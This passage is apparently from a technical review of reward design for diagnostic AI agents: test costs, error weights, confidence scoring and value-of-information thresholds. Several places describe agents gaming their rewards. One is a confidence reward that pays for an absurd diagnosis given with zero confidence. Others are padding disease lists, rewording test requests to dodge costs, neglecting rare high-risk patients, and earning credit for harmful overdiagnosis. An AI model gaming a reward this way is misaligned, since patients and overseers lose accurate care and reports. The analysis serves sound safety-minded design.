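The dollar figures in that case come from a second model, which Tan and colleagues instructed to act as a medical billing expert. They use its estimates to score agents, not to choose tests. When medical experts reviewed 143 of the estimates, the model's figures had a correlation of 0.89 with the experts' figures, but the average error was $226. A high correlation is fairly easy to achieve when prices run from tens of dollars to thousands. The estimates are probably good enough to distinguish the price of a blood test from that of a scan, but a $226 error could easily reverse the price order of two similar tests.

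### Minutes until the result

Patients in an emergency department may care more about how long they wait than about the price of a blood test. *ED-Copilot* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) was an early system that put time in the objective. It used records of 32,356 emergency visits, again from the Boston hospital. With help from emergency doctors, the researchers sorted 68 laboratory tests into 12 groups that doctors usually order together, and set each group's cost to its average completion time. Lactate takes 4 minutes, a blood count 30, urinalysis 40, a liver panel 104 and the inflammation group 178.

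ED-Copilot predicts a patient's risk instead of naming a disease. One version predicts whether the patient will die in hospital or move to intensive care within 12 hours, and another predicts whether the patient will spend more than 24 hours in the emergency department. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises the total minutes of testing.

When predicting death or intensive care, the agent cut average laboratory time from 265 minutes to 125. It suggested an average of 2.4 groups of tests, compared with the 4.7 that the patients' doctors had ordered. Its sensitivity was 75.0% and its specificity was 77.9%, compared with 72.5% and 76.9% for a strong conventional method that used every available result.

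Sun and colleagues add up the times as if the laboratory ran one group of tests after another, so the total can exceed the time a patient spends waiting. Suppose a nurse draws blood for a blood count and a liver panel together. The times add up to 134 minutes, but both results are ready after 104. Dropping the blood count would reduce the agent's penalty by 30 minutes' worth without shortening the patient's wait. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals run tests both in parallel and in sequence, and they present the sum as a first approximation. It probably reflects the laboratory's workload better than the patient's wait.

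If the agent orders a set S of tests together, a closer measure of the wait would be

delay(S) = the longest completion time in S

and the agent would add up these delays only across successive rounds of testing. Under this rule, a quick test is free whenever the agent is already waiting for a slow one. That would encourage the agent to order in batches, which suits an emergency department but could also lead to many unnecessary tests. A designer who used it would need some other penalty to limit the number.

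A minute of delay also matters more for some patients than for others. ED-Copilot's group of heart tests takes 122 minutes. It includes troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, which doctors rely on when they suspect a heart attack. A fixed penalty per minute gives this group one of the largest penalties on the list, even for the patient with chest pain who most needs it. The agent will still order the tests if the reward for catching a heart attack is large enough, so a time penalty makes it more important to set that reward correctly.

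### Discomfort, radiation and what comes afterwards

*Cost-Sensitive Diagnosis and Learning Leveraging Public Health Data* uses an online survey to estimate how much tests bother people. Its health records come from NHANES, a national survey of health and nutrition, and did not include costs, so Kachuee and colleagues at UCLA surveyed 108 people in the United States. Respondents rated the convenience of four ways of providing information from 1 to 10, taking into account time, money and discomfort. The researchers subtracted each median rating from 11 to get a cost.

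| Source of information | Cost |
|---|---|
| Questions about age, sex and similar facts | 2 |
| Questions about habits such as smoking and sleep | 4 |
| Measuring weight, height or blood pressure | 5 |
| A blood or urine test at a laboratory | 9 |

These costs encourage an agent to ask the patient questions before ordering tests. In the diabetes task, one of the trained agents usually collected questionnaire answers first because they were informative relative to their cost.

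The survey reflects patients' preferences more closely than any price list, but it is a rough measure. It gives blood and urine tests the same cost, though only the blood test needs a needle, and it doesn't cover scans. The researchers also apply the cost to each item of information, so an agent that requests ten measurements from one blood sample incurs a total cost of 90, while the respondents were rating a single visit to a laboratory. Respondents were also told to assume there was no urgency, and someone with severe abdominal pain might rate a blood test as far less of a nuisance.

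Radiation is easier to measure than discomfort, since every scan has an approximate dose. *ActiveMedAgent* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists a price, radiation dose, duration, invasiveness rating and burden rating for each test. An abdominal CT scan is listed at $800, 8 millisieverts and 20 minutes. People typically absorb two or three millisieverts a year from natural sources. However, ActiveMedAgent's reward uses only the price, so the radiation dose doesn't affect which tests the agent orders.

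An objective from a neighbouring field shows how a designer could include it. *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials* (2026) trains an agent to choose the settings of a CT scanner. Its reward is

(detectability / highest detectability) − λ × (dose − lowest dose) / (highest dose − lowest dose)

Detectability measures how clearly a lesion would be visible, and the scanner's tube current is used as a proxy for the dose. A larger λ leads to lower doses and less visible lesions. In a diagnosis agent, the same kind of penalty would be zero for ultrasound and MRI and high for CT, so it would distinguish between the two scans that have nearly equal prices on the Boston list.

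With this rescaling, a test's penalty can change when the list of tests changes. If an abdominal CT scan has the highest dose on the list, 8 millisieverts, and the other tests have none, the CT scan receives the full penalty λ. If the designer adds a scan with a dose of 16 millisieverts, the penalty for the abdominal CT falls to λ/2, although the patient absorbs the same amount of radiation. Ma and colleagues divide each price by the highest price, which has the same effect. A fixed penalty per millisievert or per dollar would avoid this problem.

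None of the systems in this section has a separate cost for the follow-up tests and procedures that a test can lead to. A scan for abdominal pain, for example, may reveal a harmless lump on a kidney, which leads to another scan and perhaps a biopsy. If the agent orders the follow-up, the reward function includes its cost. But the episode usually ends with the diagnosis, so much of the follow-up happens too late to be counted.

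Designers could add the expected follow-up to the cost of the test:

c(a) = the test's own cost + P(follow-up) × cost of the follow-up

Suppose a scan costs 0.05, one patient in ten needs follow-up for an unrelated finding, and the follow-up is as bad as six scans, or 0.30. The expected cost of ordering the scan is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.08, which is 60% more than the scan alone. The chance of follow-up depends on the patient, since older people have more harmless abnormalities. A fixed table of costs can't represent that, so the designer would need a model that estimates the chance for each patient.

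The NHANES survey asked people to include financial cost in their ratings, but no system here subtracts what an individual patient would have to pay. There is a good argument for subtracting it, because a large bill can harm a patient more than a needle does. But the bill depends on insurance, so the agent would order fewer tests for badly insured patients than for well insured patients with the same symptoms. Some patients would want that, and others would rather have the test and worry about the bill later. It seems better to show patients the price and let them choose than to have the designer set a weight in advance.

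### Charging for the number of tests and for their price

A designer can combine several measures. The environment in *EvoClinician* charges a base amount for every turn, plus a cost for each test, taken from a fixed table. It also matches different names for the same test, so an agent can't avoid the cost by rewording its request, and it applies a default cost to any test missing from the table.

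Peng and colleagues combine their three penalties in one score for a workup:

U = (1 if the diagnosis is right, otherwise 0) − 0.05 N − 0.02 C − 0.10 M

where N is the number of tests, C is their total price and M is the number of requests for tests that the record doesn't contain. Taking C in dollars, a single $15 test costs 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. Three $5 tests cost 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45, even though the total price is the same.

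The agent's reward for a whole episode depends only on whether the diagnosis is right. The program uses the formula at points where the agent is uncertain, meaning that sampling its next action several times gives different answers. The program tries the most likely actions, follows each one for a few steps and averages U over the results. The agent then earns extra reward if the action it took leads to a higher U than that average.

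Peng and colleagues removed each penalty in turn and tested the resulting agents on 750 patients. The last column is spending divided by the number of tests.

| Version | Accuracy | Tests per patient | Spending per patient | Average price of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three penalties | 53.07% | 2.10 | $36.65 | $17.45 |
| No penalty for the number of tests | 51.85% | 4.10 | $78.40 | $19.12 |
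| No penalty for price | 52.10% | 2.20 | $79.20 | $36.00 |
| No penalty for unavailable tests | 50.62% | 4.85 | $62.50 | $12.89 |

Without the penalty on number, the agent ordered almost twice as many tests at about the same average price. Without the penalty on price, it ordered about as many tests as it did with both penalties, but they cost twice as much on average. These results fit the algebra for equal costs, in which c controls how many tests the agent orders but not which ones. Total spending roughly doubled in both cases, so reporting it alone would not show whether patients had more procedures or more expensive ones.

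Accuracy barely changed when either of these penalties was missing, so the extra tests and spending did not measurably improve it. With 750 patients, an accuracy near 53% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The agent without the penalty on the number of tests spent $42 more per patient, which is odd because it was still penalised for price. At 0.02 per dollar, the extra spending should have lowered U by 0.84, almost as much as a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps the program rescales prices before applying the weight, or training didn't find the best policy. Either way, a designer who wants fewer tests should penalise their number directly rather than rely on a price penalty.

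A price penalty mainly changes which tests the agent orders, though it can also reduce their number. When Ma and colleagues raised the weight on price in steps from 0 to 10, average spending fell by 62%, from $788 to $298, while the number of items of evidence fell by only 27%, from 3.0 to 2.2. The agent mostly gave up expensive items, so the average price per item fell by about half. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

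### Four tests under each measure

The table below ranks four tests on each measure from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), with ties sharing a rank. The rankings depend heavily on the measure. The liver panel, for example, ties for cheapest on the Medicare-based prices but takes the longest to complete. CT is the most expensive on both sets of prices and ranks highest on radiation, but it ranks as the fastest test. Its time rank is doubtful because the 20-minute figure comes from a different source than the laboratory times and probably leaves out the queue for the scanner and the wait for a radiologist's report.

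| Measure of cost | Urinalysis | Blood count | Liver panel | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| List price, from Bani-Harouni and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Medicare-based price, from Peng and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Minutes, from Sun and colleagues, with CT from Ma and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Inconvenience, from the NHANES work | 1 | 1 | 1 | Not rated |
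| Radiation dose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

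## Scoring the diagnosis by what an error does to the patient

When test costs are fixed, an agent may test every patient or none, depending on U(d, y), the value the designer assigns to diagnosis d for a patient with disease y. The simplest version of U gives every right diagnosis one score and every wrong diagnosis another. Other versions give partial credit for a list of likely diseases, reward the agent for reporting its actual confidence, or penalise each error according to the harm it does.

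### When all errors count the same

Suppose the hypothetical test that flags 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones is used for a rarer disease, with a pretest probability of 5% instead of 20%.

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Negative result | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 patients with a positive result (32%) have the disease. If both kinds of error carry the same penalty, the agent does best to call these patients healthy, because it will be right 68% of the time. It also calls everyone with a negative result healthy, so the result never changes the diagnosis and the test adds nothing to the score, even when it is free. The agent learns to skip the test, misses all 50 sick patients, and is right 95% of the time. An agent that followed the test would find 45 of the 50 but would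 be right only 90% of the time.

Now suppose a missed case costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. Without the test, the agent still does best to call everyone healthy, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.50. If it follows the test, the expected loss is

(0.05 × 0.10 × 10) + (0.95 × 0.10 × 1) = 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145

The test lowers the expected loss by 0.355, which is more than the test cost of 0.05, so the agent will order it for every patient. With equal penalties and the same test cost, the agent would not order the test for any patient.

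The penalties have this effect because they move the probability at which the agent should diagnose the disease. If M is the cost of a missed case, F is the cost of a false alarm and p is the chance of disease, the agent should diagnose the disease when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed disease and a false alarm carry equal penalties, the agent should diagnose the disease only when its probability is above 50%. If a miss is penalized ten times as heavily, the threshold falls to 9.1%, so a positive result that raises the probability from 5% to 32% is enough for a diagnosis.

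A larger penalty for missed cases does not always lead to more testing, however.

| Cost of a missed case, if a false alarm costs 1 | Lowest expected loss without the test | Lowest expected loss with the test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.145 | 0.355 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.595 | 0.355 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

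Above 19, an agent without the test scores best by diagnosing the disease in every patient. At 200, even the 0.6% chance of disease that remains after a negative result is enough to justify the diagnosis, so the agent diagnoses every patient regardless of the result and the test is useless again.

Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich had to invent their penalties because none of their five medical datasets included any. They set five levels for each dataset, chosen so that "healthy" and "sick" had the same expected penalty before any test and the best policy ran some of the tests but not all. In the 5% example, the first condition requires penalizing a miss 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, which is the ratio at which the test is worth most. This makes the comparison of algorithms demanding, as they intended, but it ties the penalty to how common the disease is rather than to what happens to the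 patients. They do note that a diabetic diagnosed as healthy gets worse without treatment, that a healthy person diagnosed with diabetes is treated unnecessarily, and that the true harm of a miss depends on the patient's age and how far the disease has advanced.

### Partial credit for a list of diseases

Many agents return a ranked list of possible diseases, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Ma and colleagues score the list by the position of the patient's actual disease. ActiveMedAgent's objective is to maximise

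E[ 1/rank − λ Σ κ(a) ]

where κ(a) is the price of test a divided by the highest price on the list, and λ is the weight on price. The actual disease earns 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.2 in fifth. Moving it from fifth to second therefore adds 0.3, and moving it from second to first adds 0.5. Ma and colleagues wanted progress further down the list to count, but less than reaching the top. The score also doesn't depend on how many diseases are under consideration.

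In their main example, a patient with an eye disease, the agent obtained clinical measurements for $20 and biomarker information for $100. It then ranked the correct answer first and stopped, earning 1 before the deduction for price. The same underlying model, given all four kinds of evidence for $570, ranked the correct answer fourth and earned 0.25.

Reciprocal rank ignores how serious each disease is. If a patient is having a heart attack and the list puts it second to indigestion, the score is 0.5, the same as if the two were reversed. Reciprocal rank would not justify the test in the 5% example either, because even after a positive result, a list with "healthy" first has an expected score of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a list with the disease first. Ma and colleagues argue that moving the actual disease up the list is safer even when the top answer is wrong. That is true if a doctor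 reads the list and follows up the second entry. They also warn that their agent could learn to order too few expensive tests for rare or ambiguous cases.

If the actual disease earns credit anywhere on the list, an agent can gain by listing dozens of diseases. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) discourages this with a reward that rises when the actual disease is nearer the top and when the list is shorter. Raising one parameter shifts the emphasis from moving the actual disease up the list to shortening the list.

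Some patients have several conditions at once. For them, *TrustMed-RL* (2026) uses a Tversky score, which has the general form

matches / (matches + α × unsupported diagnoses + β × missed conditions)

with β larger than α, so that a missed condition costs more than an unsupported one. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.7 and the patient has two conditions. An agent that names only one of them scores 1/1.7 = 0.59, and an agent that names both and adds a wrong one scores 2/2.3 = 0.87. If both weights were one half, the formula would give the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, and the gap would narrow to 0.67 against 0.80. The program then converts the score into credit using fixed cut-offs. An incorrect diagnosis normally earns 0, or −0.05 if the agent did no workup at all. This scheme treats misses as worse than extras, but a missed cancer still costs the same as a missed cold.

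### Rewarding honest confidence

A designer can also score the probability that the agent attaches to its diagnosis, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do with their logarithmic bet. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) combines accuracy and confidence in one reward, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out as

R = k − (q − k)²

where k is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score. If the real chance of being right is p, the agent does best to report q = p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². A more accurate diagnosis therefore always earns more.

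A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a right answer plus the logarithmic score. If it has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. If it instead gives an absurd diagnosis with zero confidence, it earns 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns of this incentive, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates related gaming of confidence rewards on practical datasets. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap the logarithmic penalty and train the agent to name the recorded disease as a separate task, which should weaken the incentive.

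In the 5% example, the test raises the expected Brier-based reward from 0.9025 to 0.9145, because the agent can be less certain about the 140 patients with a positive result and more certain about the rest. But this gain of 0.012 is less than the test cost of 0.05, so the agent still skips the test. If a positive result is already in the record, "a 32% chance of disease" is much more useful to a doctor than "healthy", because the doctor can weigh that chance against the harm of missing the disease. However, the doctor gets this estimate only after the agent has decided which tests to order.

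### Early work on severe diseases

Doctors often investigate a serious disease even when a milder one is more likely. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, tried to train an agent to do the same. It asks about symptoms and medical history but orders no tests. The patients came from *DDXPlus* (2022), a dataset of about 1.3 million patients that lists each patient's actual disease, other plausible diseases, and how severe each disease is.

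The agent earns a reward each time it correctly rules out additional severe diseases. At the end, it is also rewarded for the share of severe diseases on the reference list that its own list includes. The researchers measured performance with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of the rate at which the agent keeps severe diseases that belong on the list (a) and the rate at which it rules out those that don't (b). The harmonic mean is low when either rate is low, so an agent can't score well by listing every severe disease or none.

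When the researchers trained the agent to name only the actual disease, it was right for 98.8% of patients but scored 10.6% on severe diseases. Training it on the full lists raised that score to 73.9%. The agent then ranked the actual disease first for only 69.7% of patients, but included it in its list for 99.8%. An agent can therefore name the right disease for almost every patient and still leave out the dangerous alternatives that a doctor would want to consider.

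The severity reward contributed little to the improvement, nearly all of which came from training on lists of diseases instead of single diseases. With all four extra rewards switched off, including the severity reward, the agent still scored 73.6%.

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores medical agents using a clinician-reviewed weight for each disease, which combines how common and how severe it is. Agents get more credit for ranking a correct diagnosis nearer the top of their list. The benchmark divides each patient's score by the best score possible for that patient. If the weight multiplies the credit for rank, this division cancels the weight for any patient with a single disease. Missing a heart attack would then lower the average score no more than missing a cold, and the weights would matter only for patients with several diseases.

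### Wrongly keeping patients and wrongly referring them

A general practitioner can treat a patient or refer them to a specialist or hospital, and the two possible errors are easy to tell apart. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this choice built from 2,428 real consultations that senior doctors had checked. The agent questions and examines a simulated patient, orders tests, and then treats or refers the patient. The paper separately reports the share of necessary referrals that the agent misses and the share of other patients that it refers unnecessarily.

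The test set has 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who did not. The results for two of the sixteen models in the main comparison, converted here into numbers of patients, show why a single accuracy figure is not enough.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary referrals missed | 77.1% (155 patients) | 40.3% (81 patients) |
| Patients referred unnecessarily | 13.4% (38 patients) | 71.8% (204 patients) |
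| Correct choices overall | 60.2% | 41.2% |

Claude had the highest share of correct choices in that comparison, at 60.2%. But it missed 74 more necessary referrals than Kimi, while Kimi made 166 more unnecessary ones. If a missed referral is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an unnecessary one, Kimi did better. If a missed referral counts ten times as much, Claude's weighted errors total 1,588 and Kimi's total 1,014.

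Chen, Liu and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters. They argue that an agent can offset a fixed penalty for unsafe decisions by making accurate diagnoses. Their program therefore keeps raising the penalty while the agent continues to make unsafe decisions, up to a cap meant to keep training stable. Missed referrals fell from 89.6% to 82.1%, and unnecessary referrals rose from 21.1% to 26.1%.

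The improvement may be small partly because the program gives missed and unnecessary referrals the same penalty of 1, even though the paper calls missed referrals high-stakes. An agent that referred no one in the test set would be wrong 41% of the time, and one that referred everyone would be wrong 59% of the time. With equal penalties, an agent that can't tell who needs a specialist does better to refer no one.

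### Rare emergencies in an average reward

Penalizing serious errors more than minor ones may still fail to protect patients with a rare emergency. Murphy and Saenz studied this with simulated patients whose severity, hidden from the agent, is none, moderate or high. In the diagnostic task, the agent can ask about 18 findings, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, before choosing one of five actions, from routine care to emergency treatment. Their table of values already gives serious errors larger penalties than minor ones.

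For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best possible policy asks four questions and starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The agent trained only on the final outcome usually asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17. Before the penalty for questions, emergency treatment was worth 0.95 and admission 0.20. Asking three more questions would have added 0.09 to the penalty, but choosing emergency treatment over admission would have gained 0.75.

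| Agent | Average reward | Reward on high-risk patients | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Outcome reward plus credit for useful questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately, best version | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately, final version | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

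Training on the outcome alone raised the average reward but lowered the reward on high-risk patients, who made up only two of the 60 test patients. Losing 0.75 on each of them lowers the average by 0.025, while asking every patient one question fewer raises it by 0.03. An ideal agent would save its questions for the patients who need them, but asking everyone fewer questions is easier to learn.

Murphy and Saenz then added what they call dense credit, a reward for each useful question along the way:

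training reward = U − 0.03n + λ Σ (uncertainty before the question − uncertainty after it)

Here n is the number of questions, and uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities for the three severity levels. Entropy is highest when all three levels are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The extra credit applies only during training, so the table compares all the agents on the original reward.

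The figures for high-risk patients come from only two patients, so they can only illustrate the problem. The 35 patients of moderate severity provide better evidence. The researchers ran the agent twelve times on each patient and checked whether at least one attempt came within 0.03 of the best possible policy's reward. Averaged over three training runs, the agent met this standard for 38% of moderate patients after training on outcomes alone and 67% after training with dense credit.

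Dense credit requires the designer to tune λ for each task. In a task about anticoagulant doses, the best policy asks an average of 2.8 questions, but the agent asked 1.2 with λ at 0.03, 2.7 at 0.1 and 4.1 at 0.2. Dense credit also did little to prevent a drop in reward on high-risk patients in a task about renewing prescriptions, where the agent had learned from good examples before reinforcement learning began. Further training on outcomes raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered its reward on high-risk patients from 0.195 to 0.032. With dense credit, the reward on high-risk patients fell to 0.043.

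Training asking and deciding separately gave the best result for high-risk patients, but Murphy and Saenz picked that version using results from the patients in the test set, and its advantage disappeared by the end of training. This agent also asked low-risk patients too many questions. Murphy and Saenz set the values of the actions by hand, and no clinicians have validated them. The study is therefore good evidence about how training can go wrong, but not about how much any patient would benefit.

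### Correct diagnoses that do not help

Murphy and Saenz point out that a question can reduce uncertainty without affecting what the doctor does next, and the same is true of a test. Suppose a patient has a cold, and a swab would show which of two viruses caused it. If the treatment is rest either way, the swab changes nothing for the patient. But a reward for naming the right disease gives the agent as much credit for telling the two viruses apart as for telling a cold from pneumonia.

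One remedy is to score the action that follows the diagnosis, as Murphy and Saenz do. Diagnoses that lead to the same treatment then earn the same score, so a test to distinguish them has no value. This can undervalue a diagnosis that helps a patient without changing the treatment. Someone with an incurable disease can learn what to expect, and relatives can learn that they may be at risk of an inherited one. A designer who values such knowledge has to include it in U as a separate benefit.

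A more serious problem is overdiagnosis, which means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient, such as a cancer so slow-growing that the patient would have died of something else first. The diagnosis is correct, so the agent earns full credit under a right-or-wrong reward, even though the patient may go through surgery and years of worry without any benefit.

Suppose a scan finds a small cancer in 10 of every 1,000 people, and only one of the ten cancers would ever cause harm. Finding the harmful one benefits that patient by 10 units, and treating each harmless one harms the patient by 2. An agent that earns 1 for each correct diagnosis gains 10 from these scans. The patients' total benefit is 10 − (9 × 2) = −8, even before subtracting the cost of the 1,000 scans. The agent would learn to look for cancers that patients would be better off not knowing about.

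This is hard to correct with medical records because doctors usually treat the cancers they find, so the records don't show which ones would have stayed harmless. A designer can estimate the harmless share from studies that compare people who had the scan with similar people who did not, and reduce the value of the diagnosis accordingly. That estimate is an average, so the designer still can't tell which one patient in ten needed the operation.

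### The objection that severity weights are value judgements

Treating a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm is a value judgement, and so is treating them as equally bad. Engineers have no special authority to make either judgement, and both ratios look more exact than they are. In the 5% example, equal penalties leave 45 more sick patients undiagnosed to spare 95 healthy people a false alarm. That might be acceptable for a mild illness that clears up by itself, but few doctors would accept it for heart attacks.

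People who disagree about the weights can still agree about the policy. With a test cost of 0.05, the agent in the 5% example should order the test and follow the result whenever a missed case is between about 3.2 and 161 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who would choose 5 and someone who would choose 50 would therefore get the same policy. A designer can try a range of weights and consult doctors and patients most carefully about the weights near which the policy changes. For instance, the choice between Claude and Kimi depends on whether a missed referral is more than 2.2 times as bad as an unnecessary one.

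A harder objection is that one table of weights treats all patients alike. A frail 90-year-old may fear an unnecessary operation more than a slow cancer, while a parent of young children may fear the cancer more. The designer could let U depend on the patient's preferences, but the agent would have to ask about them before ordering a test.

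## Setting how much accuracy a test must add

The values a designer assigns to diagnoses and the costs they assign to tests determine how much a test must improve the diagnosis before the agent has reason to order it. Clinicians can judge this minimum improvement far more easily than they can judge a weight such as 0.0084, and a designer can calculate it in one line.

### The break-even gain

Suppose the agent earns m for a right diagnosis, loses n for a wrong one and loses c for a test. If its chance of being right is q, its expected score for the diagnosis is

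qm − (1 − q)n = q(m + n) − n

Raising q by an amount g adds g(m + n) to the score. The penalty n appears in the sum because correcting an error both earns the reward and avoids the penalty. The test pays for itself if g(m + n) is greater than c, or

g > c / (m + n)

The right-hand side is the break-even gain, the smallest rise in the chance of a correct diagnosis that offsets the test's cost. In the first fictitious example, m and n were both 1 and c was 0.05, so the break-even gain was 2.5 percentage points. The test raised the share of correct diagnoses from 80% to 90%, a gain of 10 points, or four times the break-even gain. When c rose to 0.25, the break-even gain rose to 12.5 points, so the same 10-point gain was too small to offset the cost.

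The inverse of the fraction is the test trade-off, the number of tests one accepts for one more correct diagnosis. It is 40 when c is 0.05 and 8 when c is 0.25. A doctor can probably say whether one more correct diagnosis justifies 40 blood tests, or 40 CT scans, but may have no opinion about a c of 0.05. Doubling m, n and c together does not change the trade-off, so it is also the right way to compare weights from different papers.

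### The probabilities at which a test pays

The break-even gain assumes that all errors carry the same penalty. When they don't, the designer needs a more general measure from 1960s decision theory, the value of information. This is the expected score if the agent chooses a diagnosis after seeing the test result, minus the expected score if it chooses without it. A test is worth ordering when its value of information exceeds its cost.

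Take the 90% test again, with a missed case costing 10 and a false alarm costing 1. If the pretest probability is p, an agent that doesn't test can call everyone healthy, for an expected loss of 10p, or call everyone sick, for an expected loss of 1 − p. An agent that tests and follows the result has an expected loss of

(p × 0.10 × 10) + ((1 − p) × 0.10 × 1) + c = 0.1 + 0.9p + c

This is less than 10p when p is above (0.1 + c)/9.1, and less than 1 − p when p is below (0.9 − c)/1.9. Testing is worthwhile only when p is between those two values.

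| Test cost c | Testing pays above | Testing pays below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 3.8% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 21% |
| 0.73 or more | Never | Never |

Pauker and Kassirer described the same two limits for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower limit, and should treat without testing above the upper one. As the test becomes more expensive, both limits move toward 9.1%, the probability at which an agent without the test would switch from "healthy" to "sick". A result is most useful there because the agent has the least reason to prefer either answer.

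The test trade-off at the lower threshold can also be stated per case found. With c at 0.05, an agent at that threshold orders about 67 tests and raises between six and seven false alarms for each sick patient it finds. With c at 0.5, it orders about 17 tests and raises between one and two false alarms for each sick patient it finds. Someone can judge which of these is closer to good practice without having seen the reward function.

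### A patient who may have sepsis

In *DECIDE-Lab*, Allenbrand (2026) applies the value of information to laboratory tests. Allenbrand works for Quest Diagnostics, which sells such tests, but much of the paper explains when not to order one. It proves that even a free test has no value if the same action is best after every possible result. The proof uses the fact that the probabilities after the test average out to the pretest probability. If treating is best after both a positive and a negative result, then it was already best before the test, and testing doesn't change the patient's expected outcome.

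The main example is a 71-year-old with suspected pneumonia, low blood pressure and signs of organ failure. A doctor must decide whether to start antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or to keep observing. The probability of bacterial sepsis is 30%. Treating a patient who has it or observing one who doesn't scores 100, unnecessary treatment scores 45, and a missed case scores 0. Treatment has the higher expected score when the probability is above 35.5%, so without a test the doctor would observe, for an expected score of 70.

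In the example, procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, has a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 79%. A positive result raises the probability of sepsis to 61%, which favours treatment, and a negative one lowers it to 11%. Following the result gives an expected score of 85.02, which is 15.02 higher than deciding without the test. The test is worth ordering if its cost, including the delay and the burden on the patient, is below that difference. Allenbrand sets the cost at 3, which leaves a net gain of 12.02. At that cost, the two threshold formulas show that the test is useful for pretest probabilities between about 16% and 61%.

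The result depends heavily on the score for unnecessary treatment. In Allenbrand's scores, a missed case of sepsis is only 1.8 times as bad as a course of antibiotics that the patient didn't need. If it were ten times as bad, the doctor should treat at any probability above 9.1%. Even a negative procalcitonin result leaves the probability at 11%, so the doctor should treat this patient whatever the result, and the test would be worthless. Allenbrand presents the scores as illustrations and recommends reporting the range of values over which the choice of test stays the same. Allenbrand also warns that tests should not delay treatment when sepsis is likely enough.

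### Tests that pay only as part of a plan

The gain from a test depends on the results already available. Allenbrand's example includes a lactate test, which costs half as much as procalcitonin but is less informative. Lactate has a net value of 3.19 on its own, but after procalcitonin neither lactate result would move the probability across 35.5%, so ordering it would only lose its cost of 1.5. Starting with lactate is no better, because procalcitonin would be worth ordering after either lactate result and the patient would have both tests when one was enough.

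The opposite can also happen. Suppose the pretest probability is only 1% for the same 90% test, with a missed case worth 10, a false alarm worth 1 and c at 0.05. One positive result raises the probability to 8.3%, still below the 9.1% threshold, so the test can't change the diagnosis and seems worthless. Now suppose the agent can also order a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's. It orders the second test only if the first is positive, and diagnoses the disease only if both are positive.

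| Expected loss per patient | No tests | Two-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0.010 |
| Tests | 0 | 0.055 |
| Total | 0.100 | 0.084 |

The plan is worth following, although its first test would never be worth ordering on its own. A program that evaluates one test at a time would miss this plan, but reinforcement learning can find it, at least in principle, because the agent's score covers the whole episode. Another test is worth ordering when the expected score from continuing, with the best choices afterwards, exceeds the score from stopping by more than the test's cost. Allenbrand proves this rule for laboratory tests, and it replaces the simple break-even gain whenever one result can lead to another test.

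### What the 2019 weights imply

The automated search that Chen and colleagues used to set their weights settled on 0.8743 for a right diagnosis, 0.7075 for a wrong one and 0.0084 for each test. The diagnosis comes one step after the tests, and a discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward worth 1% less for each step of delay. The break-even gain is therefore

0.0084 / (0.99 × (0.8743 + 0.7075)) ≈ 0.0054

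Under this reward function, a test is worth ordering if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by only 0.54 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis per 186 tests. The agent's bonus for abnormal results, which this calculation leaves out, lowers that threshold further.

Whether 186 tests is too many depends on the tests and the disease. Blood tests can share a sample, but if each has a specificity of 95%, then 186 tests on people without the conditions being tested for produce about nine false positives. That may be acceptable for catching leukaemia early but not for telling two mild infections apart, yet the reward function applies the same trade-off between tests and accuracy to both.

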